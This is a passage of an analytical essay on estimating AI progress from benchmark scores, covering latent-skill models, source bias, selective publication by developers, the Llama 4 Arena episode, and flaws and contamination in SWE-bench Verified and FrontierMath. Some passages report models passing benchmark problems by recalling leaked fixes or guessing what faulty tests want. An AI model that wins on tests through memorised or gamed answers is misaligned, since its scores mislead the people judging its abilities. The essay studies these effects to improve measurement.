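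The large gain of 1,000 over a single skill overstates the case for describing AI models with four skills. For this comparison, the lab put back the tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, which it had already found to fit poorly on one scale. Some of the gain must come from separating people from AI models, so it doesn't show how much four skills would improve an index of AI models alone.

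### A process model inside the measurement

The assumption about releases is a process model, since it describes how capability changes over time. Ho and colleagues fit their model without using dates, so the fit can't have imposed the steady rise they found. The lab's fit could have imposed one, because it assumes that later releases are likely to be better.

How much this matters depends on how well testers have measured an AI model. Suppose the previous release in its family is known to be at 160, and the prior expects a gain of 7 points in half a year, with an s.d. of 4. (These numbers are invented.) The new release's scores alone put it at 161, which would be growth of only 2 points a year. The fit averages the two gains, weighting each by its inverse variance:

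| S.d. of the estimate from scores alone | Gain after using the prior | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 11.6 |

The fewer scores an AI model has, the closer its estimated growth is to the prior's 14 points a year. The prior would also pull the estimate of a sudden acceleration toward that rate, so any change in the trend looks smaller than it was. It also narrows the intervals. In the middle row, two sources of information, each with an s.d. of 4, combine to give an s.d. of 2.8, as if someone had run more tests.

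The UN's child mortality model also includes a process model in its fit. This is reasonable in principle, since a country's mortality rarely jumps and a company rarely releases a flagship model worse than its last. But the newest AI models have the fewest results, so the process model's assumption most affects the recent part of the trend, where analysts are looking for a change. Using the smooth result as evidence that progress is steady would therefore be circular.

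Legacy QA is an extreme case, because the positions of today's AI models on this skill come from the priors. Testers last ran the eight benchmarks that define it most purely on models from mid-2024 or earlier, most of which already scored around 90%, and never ran them on a frontier model. The lab sensibly left Legacy QA out of its forecasts. For the other skills, it used only models whose ability it could estimate fairly precisely, except for some frontier releases, whose estimates the prior is most likely to have moved.

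An analyst could test the assumption's influence by estimating the growth rate with and without it. This is awkward with four skills, because different runs produce different sets of skills when the assumption is dropped. Epoch AI's single scale can be fitted without the assumption.

### Two solutions and wide intervals

Even the final version didn't give the same result on every run. All ten runs found the same four skills, but four runs placed the human groups an average of 2.7 units lower on Agentic Capabilities and 0.7 units higher on Fluid Intelligence than the other six did. Both solutions fit the scores equally well.

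The forecasts depend heavily on which solution is right. On Fluid Intelligence, the frontier has probably passed the average human and will reach the domain experts by spring 2027 in the majority solution, but is still below the average human in the minority solution. On Agentic Capabilities, the frontier will pass committees of experts by mid-2027 in the majority solution and will soon be above every human group in the minority solution.

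The frontier follows the same path in both solutions over the year and a half in which the lab measured the recent rate of progress, so the solutions differ in how far AI has to go but not in how fast it has recently moved. A rate estimated over a longer period may be less reliable, because the minority solution also gives nine AI models from 2022 and 2023 higher scores on Agentic Capabilities. If any of them held the record at the time, growth since then would be slower under that solution.

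Finally, the lab checked whether the intervals for individual scores were the right width. If they were, about 10% of observed scores would fall in each tenth of the predicted distribution. Too many fell near the middle, so the intervals were wider than necessary, which is fairly harmless. But the check covers only the scores. It can't reveal a bias that raises all recent results together, because the model was fitted to data that already included the bias.

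The leave-one-out comparison did not test the growth rate either. Predicting an AI model's missing score is easier when the fit can use that model's other scores and those of its successors. The lab lists as future work a test on an older snapshot of the data, like the one demographers ran on the UN's model.

### When several skills predict better than one

A much fuller dataset, WILD, gives a better idea of when extra skills are worth having. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) had 65 AI models each answer all 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and they ran every model in the same software framework.

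A single factor explained almost 70% of the variation in the answers. Krumdick and colleagues compared the data with random numbers of the same dimensions and found that up to three factors were stronger than chance would produce. So one capability score captures most of the differences between AI models but leaves a good deal unexplained.

To test whether the remainder helps with prediction, they fitted their statistical models to 55 of the AI models. They then used a few answers from each of the other ten to predict its accuracy on whole tasks it had not yet attempted, and repeated this with 20 different splits. A version with three dimensions, including a general ability that counts for every question, was off by less than 7 percentage points after 16 well-chosen questions and less than 6 after 128.

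With few questions, the extra dimensions added little. When Krumdick and colleagues gave all ten AI models the same fixed set of questions, one dimension did about as well as three until they had asked 32 questions. With 16 questions chosen separately for each AI model, three dimensions were better for mathematics and one was better for SQuAD, a reading test. With 128, three dimensions were better on every task. When all the answers came from a single task, though, a plain version with three dimensions predicted the other tasks rather badly.

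Krumdick and colleagues improved the results for small samples by pulling the fit towards a single dimension unless the answers clearly supported more. This is an alternative to the lab's assumption about releases, and it has an advantage for estimating growth rates because it doesn't refer to time. It is unclear whether it would be enough for a table with six scores per test-taker.

The evidence here is limited because WILD consists mainly of short tasks and the main analysis excludes reasoning models, which have led the field since late 2024. A small trial with Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no clear loss of accuracy when the model reasoned before answering. But WILD includes few long agentic tasks, where the lab found a separate skill.

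### Noise by benchmark, not by tester

None of these versions lets the noise level depend on who ran a test or when. The table compares them with the UN's model.

| Statistical model | Noise level differs by | Bias term for sources | Uses time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ho and colleagues | Nothing | No | No |
| Current Epoch index | Benchmark | No | No |
| Four skills | Benchmark | No | Yes, within families |
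| UN child mortality | Survey and type of source | Yes | Yes |

A noise level for each benchmark can sometimes replace separate noise levels for each tester and period. If Epoch AI runs every AI model on a benchmark itself, the benchmark's noise level is also Epoch AI's noise level as a tester. And since most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, each benchmark's noise level applies to roughly one period.

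The substitute fails when several testers contribute to one benchmark. Suppose ten scores come from a careful tester with a standard deviation of 3 points and ten from careless testers with a standard deviation of 9. The fit will estimate a common noise level of about 6.7 points and weight all twenty scores equally, although the careful scores should get nine times the weight of the others. The equally weighted average of all twenty has a standard error of 1.5 points, compared with 0.95 for the ten careful scores alone, so including the careless scores makes the estimate worse.

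Bias is a bigger problem. If the careless testers' scores are also 6 points too high, the common noise level rises only from 6.7 to 7.3 points. The fit treats the bias as slightly more scatter, so the AI models with inflated scores keep most of their advantage.

Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that developers may publish only flattering results. To counter this, it adds its own tests and those of independent leaderboards, which report every result. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If a third of the scores are 6 points too high, the average is still 2 points too high, and this error changes whenever the mix of sources changes. The mix does vary, because Epoch AI took the scores for a set of older benchmarks from developers' reports.

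A Bayesian fit could easily include a bias and a noise level for each tester, but estimating them requires scores from two testers for the same AI model on the same benchmark. Epoch AI keeps only the best score for each model on each benchmark, so it discards one score from every such pair.

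## Llama 4 and scores that depend on who reports them

Separate bias terms for each source are worth adding only if sources differ enough to affect the trend. The best-known case in which they did is Meta's release of Llama 4 in April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) presented Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time.

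The experimental version of Llama 4 ranked second on LMArena, but people could not download that version. LMArena also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The ranks exaggerate the difference somewhat, because many models had nearly the same rating. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which the model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth.

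LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't forbid customised versions and that the model's name on the site included "Experimental". Meta denied having inflated its results. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

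An analyst who entered 1417 as Maverick's rating would have credited it with a different model's result. More votes would have made that rating more precise, but it would still have belonged to the other model.

### Testing many variants in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues studied how developers prepare for the Arena. Most of them work at Cohere, an AI company that enters its own models there. Developers could test many variants privately and publish only the best one's score. The researchers combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 to find privately tested models. They identified 27 private variants from Meta and 10 from Google, plus 16 from Meta on a separate vision leaderboard, but none from academic laboratories.

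The size of the resulting bias is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it but report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation draws scores from a normal distribution whose spread the researchers chose arbitrarily, and that this spread determines the result. In LMArena's own simulation, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good variants should be rated about 14 points too high.

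Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site, entering the same small Cohere model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Each rating had an error margin of about 20 points, so the 17-point gap is unsurprising, as LMArena replied. But a developer who publishes the higher of two such ratings gains about 6 points on average. Two different variants of a larger Cohere model received 1059 and 1097. This gap is about twice its standard error, so the higher-rated one was probably better.

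LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that helping developers find their best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that fresh votes after release gradually remove the luck from that variant's score. If a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena planned to label its model's rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. This defence assumes that the developer releases the variant it selected, but with Llama 4, Meta released a different one.

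The Arena also gives developers training data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the result doesn't carry over to human votes. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how much training on Arena data raises Arena scores. Any such effect could grow as developers accumulate data.

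### Three parts of the error in a published score

The error in a published score has three parts: sampling error, differences in setup, and selection of what to publish.

Sampling error has two causes. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions, from "prediction noise", which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the prediction noise in comparisons between models was about twice the data noise, so repeating each question and averaging the results reduces the error a good deal.

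A growth rate depends on differences between models, and Wang gives a rule of thumb for these. If two models answer the same *n* questions once each, and one of them has an accuracy of *p*, then

> standard error of the difference ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The standard error of the difference between two similar models' scores is no larger than that of a single score, because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. For a single score of 50% on 500 questions, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. On HumanEval, which has only 164 coding problems, a difference has to reach about 8 points to be statistically significant, or 2 to 4 points if the tester averages over many attempts.

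Scores on long tasks with tools are noisy too. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, recorded 60,000 attempts at the coding tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two scaffolds. The score for the same model and scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run.

Differences in setup can have much larger effects. The table gives some measured examples. The first four come from Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. The last two come from the independent tester Vals AI, as reported in *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* and in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

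| What differed | Model and benchmark | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt and sampling settings | gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80% |
| Scaffold | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | up to 11% |
| Scaffold | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | up to 15% |
| Software interface to the model | MiniMax's model, tau-bench | 23 points |
| Counting refusals as failures | Claude Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.2% to 55.6% |
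| Counting refusals as failures | Claude Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% to 79.0% |

The effect in the first row could be chance, since GPQA Diamond has only 198 graduate-level science questions. Refusals affect scores because Anthropic's models decline many questions about biology and computer security. Vals AI passed those questions to an older Claude model, so the score depends on whether the older model's answers count. Across Vals AI's whole set of benchmarks, this choice changed Claude Fable 5's result by only 0.2 points.

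Scores also depend on which answer formats the tester accepts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, rose from 36 to 43 on the firm's index, while Maverick rose from 49 to 50, according to The Decoder.

Selection is harder to measure, because outsiders rarely see the results that a developer didn't publish. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, provides a partial view by comparing archived versions of the announcement for OpenAI's September 2026 launch of GPT-6 Astra. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. On FrontierMath's Tier 4, the reported score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. On a cybersecurity test, the score of OpenAI's older GPT-5.6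 Sol rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, because the new figure came from a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy.

Two Anthropic models' scores rose on a healthcare benchmark, so not every change favoured OpenAI. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimates. The changes show that several numbers were available for the same model and benchmark, but not that OpenAI picked flattering ones. In the announcement, OpenAI also said how it chose scores for its own models: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort."

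### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Astra's results on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 show the effect of that rule. ARC Prize tested the model at six levels of reasoning effort with each scaffold. With the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it selected to carry forward. With OpenAI's scaffold, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long conversations.

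| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch gave a score of 98.6%, which matches the result at maximum effort. The published announcement gave 99.9%, which matches the best result at any effort. Choosing the best effort level therefore added 1.3 points, while the choice of scaffold added about 36 points at maximum effort.

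ARC Prize ran all twelve tests itself, and its result with OpenAI's scaffold agrees with OpenAI's published figure. A data model with one bias term for developers and another for independent testers would not account for the difference between ARC Prize's two figures, because both are independent results.

Mixing scaffolds can badly distort a measure of progress. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra used OpenAI's scaffold and Sol used the standard one, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. With the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%. On the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI uses, the mixed comparison makes the gain in capability look about three times as large. Sol would probably also have scored higher with OpenAI's scaffold, since changing two settings had tripled its score in July.

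### What a data model could use

Demographers predict a survey's bias and variance from its characteristics, such as its type and recall period. For AI scores, the obvious candidates are these:

| Characteristic | Use in a data model | Is it usually public? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who ran the test | Source bias | Often, but compilations may obscure it |
| Number of questions | Sampling error | Yes for public benchmarks, not always for internal ones |
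| Attempts per question | Sampling error, selection of the best attempt | Sometimes |
| Prompt, tools, effort and grading | Bias from setup | Only in part |
| Date relative to release | Early faults and later revisions | The date usually, the reason for a revision rarely |

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that OpenAI's technical report on Astra doesn't even give the number of questions in its internal hallucination test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemical and biological risks often give some basic information about prompts and tools, but too little to judge whether a better setup would have changed the result.

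The date of a test matters because independent testers often have faulty access to new models. When Epoch AI ran open models through several hosting companies, some of the companies cut answers short or returned nothing, and these problems were worse for a newer model than for an established one. First scores may therefore be too low, which would bias the newest part of the trend downward unless testers repeat their early tests. Repeating them would make the model appear to improve after its release.

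*Evaluation Cards* (2026) shows how little overlap there is for estimating biases. Of 49,865 model-benchmark combinations in its database, 98.2% have results from only one party, and just 180 have results from both the developer and an outside tester. For those 180, developers provided none of the basic information needed to repeat the test, while outside testers provided about 17% of it.

A sample of 180 pairs would be plenty to estimate a single constant bias. If the gap between the two scores varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average gap has a standard error of 0.7 points. But if the pairs are spread evenly over ten developers and three years, each developer has only six pairs a year. The estimated change in a developer's bias from one year to the next then has a standard error of 5.8 points, so drift would have to be very large to be detected.

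Developers' scores can look quite accurate when someone else runs the same benchmark. Epoch AI compared its own results on GPQA Diamond with published ones for eight leading models, including Llama 4 Maverick (67% against a published 69.8%), and found no significant difference for any model. It concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. For the seven models whose published scores came from the developer, those scores were on average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, with a standard error of about 1 point if the errors are independent. The comparison therefore rules out a large bias on this benchmark, but not one of 2 or 3 points. GPQA Diamond is also a simple multiple-choice test, which leaves less room for differences in setup than a long task with tools.

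### Results that nobody publishes

Statisticians call data "missing at random" if, given the observed data, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. Unpublished AI scores don't meet this condition, because developers have more reason to publish results that make their models look good. A missing score is therefore probably lower than the model's other scores suggest.

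Suppose a model's scores differ from what its capability predicts by a standard deviation of 10 points, about the typical size of Ho and colleagues' prediction errors. If the developer runs many benchmarks and publishes only the better half of the results, relative to those predictions, the published scores will be 8 points too high on average. In the middle of a benchmark with a slope like WeirdML's, 8 points corresponds to 4 points on the Epoch index, or more than three months of progress at the recent rate.

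As in the worked example, giving the developer's scores a larger variance can reduce this bias but not remove it. If half of a model's scores come from its developer and half from an unbiased tester, doubling the standard deviation assigned to the developer's scores reduces the error in the average from 4 points to 1.6. If all the scores come from the developer, the error remains 8 points. Often only the developer's scores are available just after a release, so the newest models would keep the largest error and progress would seem to have sped up.

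Estimating the variance from the data would make the problem worse, because with the lower half missing, the published scores have a standard deviation of only 6 points. A statistical model without a bias term would treat the developer's scores as more precise than those of a tester who publishes everything, and would give them almost three times the weight.

The bias can also change over time. If developers gain more benchmarks to choose from and go from publishing the best half of their results to the best quarter, the overstatement rises from 8 points to about 13.

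A bias term based on overlap corrects only some of this. An outside tester who repeats a published benchmark can find an inflated setup or a lucky run. But if the model really is unusually good at that benchmark, the repeated test will confirm the score without revealing that the developer chose the benchmark selectively. Detecting that requires results on benchmarks the developer left out, like those in Ho and colleagues' check for selective reporting. Singh and colleagues propose preventing the problem by requiring the Arena to publish every variant's score and limiting how many variants a developer may test at once.

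### Do developers know best?

When a developer reports a higher score than an independent tester, the independent score may be wrong. Developers know which settings, tools and interfaces their models work best with, and an outsider who gets these wrong will underestimate what a model can do. The rejected answers from Llama 4 Scout were due to an independent tester's mistake, as were some of the failures that Epoch AI traced to hosting companies. Epoch AI accepts that, although a standard scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, finding out what the best models can do requires leading products such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

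This is a good argument for letting developers choose the setup, and for questioning independent testers' scores as a measure of the frontier. It doesn't justify publishing only the best of several results or testing a model that customers won't get. An outside tester can also use the developer's setup, as ARC Prize did, and publish every result.

To estimate the growth rate, an analyst has to define the setup the same way throughout the series. If developers use their own setups, the trend includes improvements in scaffolds as well as in models. That is reasonable for tracking what people can do with AI, but it doesn't isolate progress in the models themselves. A fixed scaffold avoids this, but if new models increasingly depend on features it lacks, it will understate each generation by more than the last and make progress look too slow. ARC Prize now publishes results for both scaffolds,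 so an analyst can estimate a separate rate for each and check whether the gap between them is growing.

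## SWE-bench Verified and benchmarks whose quality changes

A benchmark can become a worse measure of capability as it ages, so a series of scores can drift even if the tester never changes the setup. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of AI programming from 2024 to early 2026, is a well-documented example.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from twelve open-source Python projects. Each began as an issue, which is a report of a bug or a request for a change, and each has a human-written fix that the project's maintainers accepted. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix. The tester then runs two sets of automatic tests that the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second checks that everything else still works. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

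Many problems in the original SWE-bench of 2023 were unfair because the description was too vague or the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset meant to avoid these faults. Three developers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

Scores then rose quickly. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an Epoch AI report by Brand and Denain (2025), gives a score of 33.2% for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, with its better scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 70.2% in early 2025. The record was 74.9% when GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and only 80.9% six months later. Either progress had slowed or the benchmark was running out of problems that a model could fairly solve.

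### Two audits of the hard problems

Brand and Denain examined by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best submissions had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Extending that rate to the other unsolved problems gave an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark, and including problems that only one or two submissions had solved raised it to 10%. Their final estimate was 5% to 10%.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports far more errors. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 of these problems (59.4%), which make up 16.4% of the full benchmark.

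- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded details that the description didn't mention. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

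The audits disagree mainly about what counts as a fault. At Brand and Denain's rate of 14 invalid problems in 40, OpenAI's 138 problems would have contained about 48 invalid ones instead of 82. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and Brand and Denain had chosen harder problems, where one would expect more faults. They also thought their own criteria were strict. Estimates of the error rate for the same 500 problems therefore range from roughly 5% to 16%.

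Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers, from three of the twelve projects, to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of them. Lenient tests distort the estimated growth rate only if the share of undeserved passes changes from one generation of models to the next.

### Solutions in the training data

Developers train models on public code, which includes the projects in SWE-bench Verified and the accepted fixes. OpenAI first noticed the effect of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. For one of these problems, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the description doesn't specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

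OpenAI then had GPT-5 question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini could do this from just a problem's identification number. OpenAI gave examples instead of a count, so it's hard to say how many points memorization added to any model's score. The 31 near-impossible problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the rise from 74.9% to 80.9%, though earlier models may have solved some of them too.

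In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to do the same. It argued that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflected how much models had been exposed to it during training.

### Four causes of drift

Leaked solutions and faulty tests can both change a benchmark's quality. They affect an estimated growth rate in different directions and at different times.

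| Cause | Effect on the estimated rate | When it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solutions enter the training data | Upward while the memorised share grows | From the first models trained on the solutions |
| Developers train for the type of task | Upward while the practice spreads | After the benchmark becomes a standard |
| Faulty questions lower the ceiling | Downward | Late, as scores approach the ceiling |
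| Somebody revises the benchmark or its tools | Either way | At the date of the revision |

Memorised solutions don't always make progress look too fast. If a model would solve a share *p* of the problems unaided and has memorised a share *m*, and the two are unrelated, its score is

> *p* + *m*(1 − *p*)

Memorised fixes can bias the estimated growth rate in either direction, depending on how much more the later models remembered, which nobody has measured. Suppose true performance rises from 30% to 80%. If the share of issues whose fixes the models have memorised grows from zero to 20% over the same period, the scores are 30% and 84%, and the gain in capability estimated with Epoch AI's S-shaped curve is 12% too large. If that share was 20% throughout, the scores are 44% and 84%, and the estimated gain is 15% too small, because memorisation raises a weaker model's score more. Half of the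 issues in SWE-bench Verified date from 2020 or earlier, so even the first models tested on it had probably seen some of the fixes.

Developers can also train a model for the type of task without ever using the test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt gave older and newer open models the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing them. Newer models had scored higher than older ones built with similar computing power, but that advantage largely disappeared after the extra training. Hardt, who has since written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

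A later result on SWE-bench Verified is consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model with a scaffold called Agentless, while Brand and Denain report 33% with Epoch AI's tools. They think developers optimise models for some scaffolds more than others. Some models also failed because they couldn't operate Epoch AI's tools, so the 25-point gap doesn't measure specialised training alone.

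Such training does make a model better at fixing Python bugs. It biases an estimate of progress when an analyst treats that improvement as a rise in general capability.

Revisions can be hard to spot because the benchmark usually keeps its name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists a major upgrade of the scaffold, software environment and token limits on 12 February 2026, after which scores improved significantly. Epoch AI retested key models and by default plots only results from the new version. An analyst who joined the old series to the new one would see an apparent burst of progress that month. The set of problems has also varied, because some don't run reliably on every tester's computers. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, while Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and later all 500. This variation matters less, since leaving out the 16 problems that Epoch AI excludes changes GPT-5 Mini's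 score by only 0.1 points.

### The ceiling and the slowdown

The apparent slowdown after August 2025 depends on the ceiling one assumes. With a ceiling *c*, the gain in capability between two scores *s*₁ and *s*₂ is

> ln(*s*₂ / (*c* − *s*₂)) − ln(*s*₁ / (*c* − *s*₁))

in units that depend on the benchmark's slope. The table applies this to the scores above, using a period of 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

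| Assumed ceiling | Gain per year, GPT-4o to GPT-5 | Gain per year, August 2025 to February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 1.43 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 1.55 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 1.71 | 1.17 |
| 83.6% | 2.06 | 2.49 |

If every problem is sound, growth halved. If Brand and Denain's upper estimate is right, it fell by about a third. If all 82 problems that OpenAI's auditors faulted are impossible, the ceiling is 83.6% and growth rose by a fifth. (The scaffolds differed too, so the figures show how sensitive the estimate is and shouldn't be taken as a measurement of progress.)

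The lowest ceiling turned out to be wrong, because an Anthropic model later scored 93.9%. Even if it solved every sound problem, it must also have passed at least 51 of the 82 faulty ones. It may have guessed what the tests wanted, or remembered it. A fixed ceiling therefore doesn't describe the benchmark well. A better formula, with *f* for the faulty share and *m* now for the chance of passing a faulty problem, is

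> score = (1 − *f*) × *p* + *f* × *m*

With *f* at 16.4%, *m* has to be at least 63% for that model. For a model that has never seen the fixes, *m* might be close to zero. So the faulty problems hold scores down at first. Later, as models' memory or guessing improves, scores can rise even if the models do no better on the sound problems.

### Repairing and replacing benchmarks

Moving to a newer benchmark did not solve the problem for long. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and a review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 of them were broken. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged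 task, and the total judged broken was 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and it withdrew its recommendation.

Here, too, the best score is higher than the share of sound tasks, partly because the grading is lenient. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the main fault the engineers named most often was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. Treating 70% as the highest achievable score would therefore be as misleading as using 100%.

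AI models have made such audits cheaper. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that University of Colorado researchers Liang Yue and Eric Vance had twelve models answer 5,406 MMLU questions. The answer key was wrong for 63 of the 69 disputed questions, and in 61 cases the models' shared answer was right.

FrontierMath went through a similar review in 2026. In January, Epoch AI corrected two Tier 4 problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. For one, it only had to regrade the old answers. The other had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored above 10%. In May, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems.

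The revised version came out on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and 12 corrected and 7 removed in Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives 338 remaining problems, 295 of them in Tiers 1 to 3. Tier 4 therefore shrank from 50 problems to 43, and 38% of the original 50 were corrected or removed.

If the original Tier 4 marked every answer to a faulty problem as wrong, its ceiling was 62%. A model able to solve 60% of the sound problems would have scored about 37% before the revision and about 60% after it. Tier 4 scores rose from 5% in July 2025 to 98% in September 2026, but the first score is from the old version and the second is from the new one. Correcting the first score for the ceiling raises it only to about 8%, so most of the rise is real. Splicing the two versions would cause a much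 larger error for a model in the middle of the range.

In October 2026, Epoch AI also began to review other people's benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes these Benchmark Reviews as an auditing initiative that should give people a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Reviewers classify a benchmark as verified or flawed, or state that there is not enough information. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", although the same page still gives the 5% to 10% error rate from 2025. Such a label is of limited use for estimating a trend unless it has a date, because a benchmark that can't rank the models of 2026 may still have measured the progress of 2024 quite well.

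### An index that changes its tests

Composite indexes have the same problem when their operators replace old tests with harder ones. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of scores on benchmarks that Artificial Analysis runs itself. The blogger datamager noticed that its top score was 69 in August 2025, when GPT-5 led, but 61 by the time GPT-5.6 was out. The score fell because Artificial Analysis had added harder tests, on which every model scored lower, not because the models had become worse. The index's past and present scores therefore don't form one series. It had reached its fifth version by October 2026, when *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (Lambert, 2026) reviewed the benchmarking industry.

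Models that have scores on two versions can link them. Say that two such models scored 60 and 70 on the old version and 40 and 55 on the new one. The straight line through these points is

> old score = 33.3 + 0.67 × new score

A newer model's score of 61 on the new version is then equivalent to 74 on the old one. The headline record fell from 70 to 61, even though the best model improved by 4 points on the old scale.

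datamager linked four versions of the index in a similar way, using item response theory and archived copies of the leaderboard. On the resulting scale, which sets OpenAI's o1 at 1200, GPT-5 has 1571 points and GPT-5.6 Sol has 1900. Once the method has assigned a score to a model, that score never changes. This keeps the published history stable, but an error in a model's first score becomes permanent and carries over to every model that the method later compares with it. Epoch AI instead re-estimates all models whenever new results come in.

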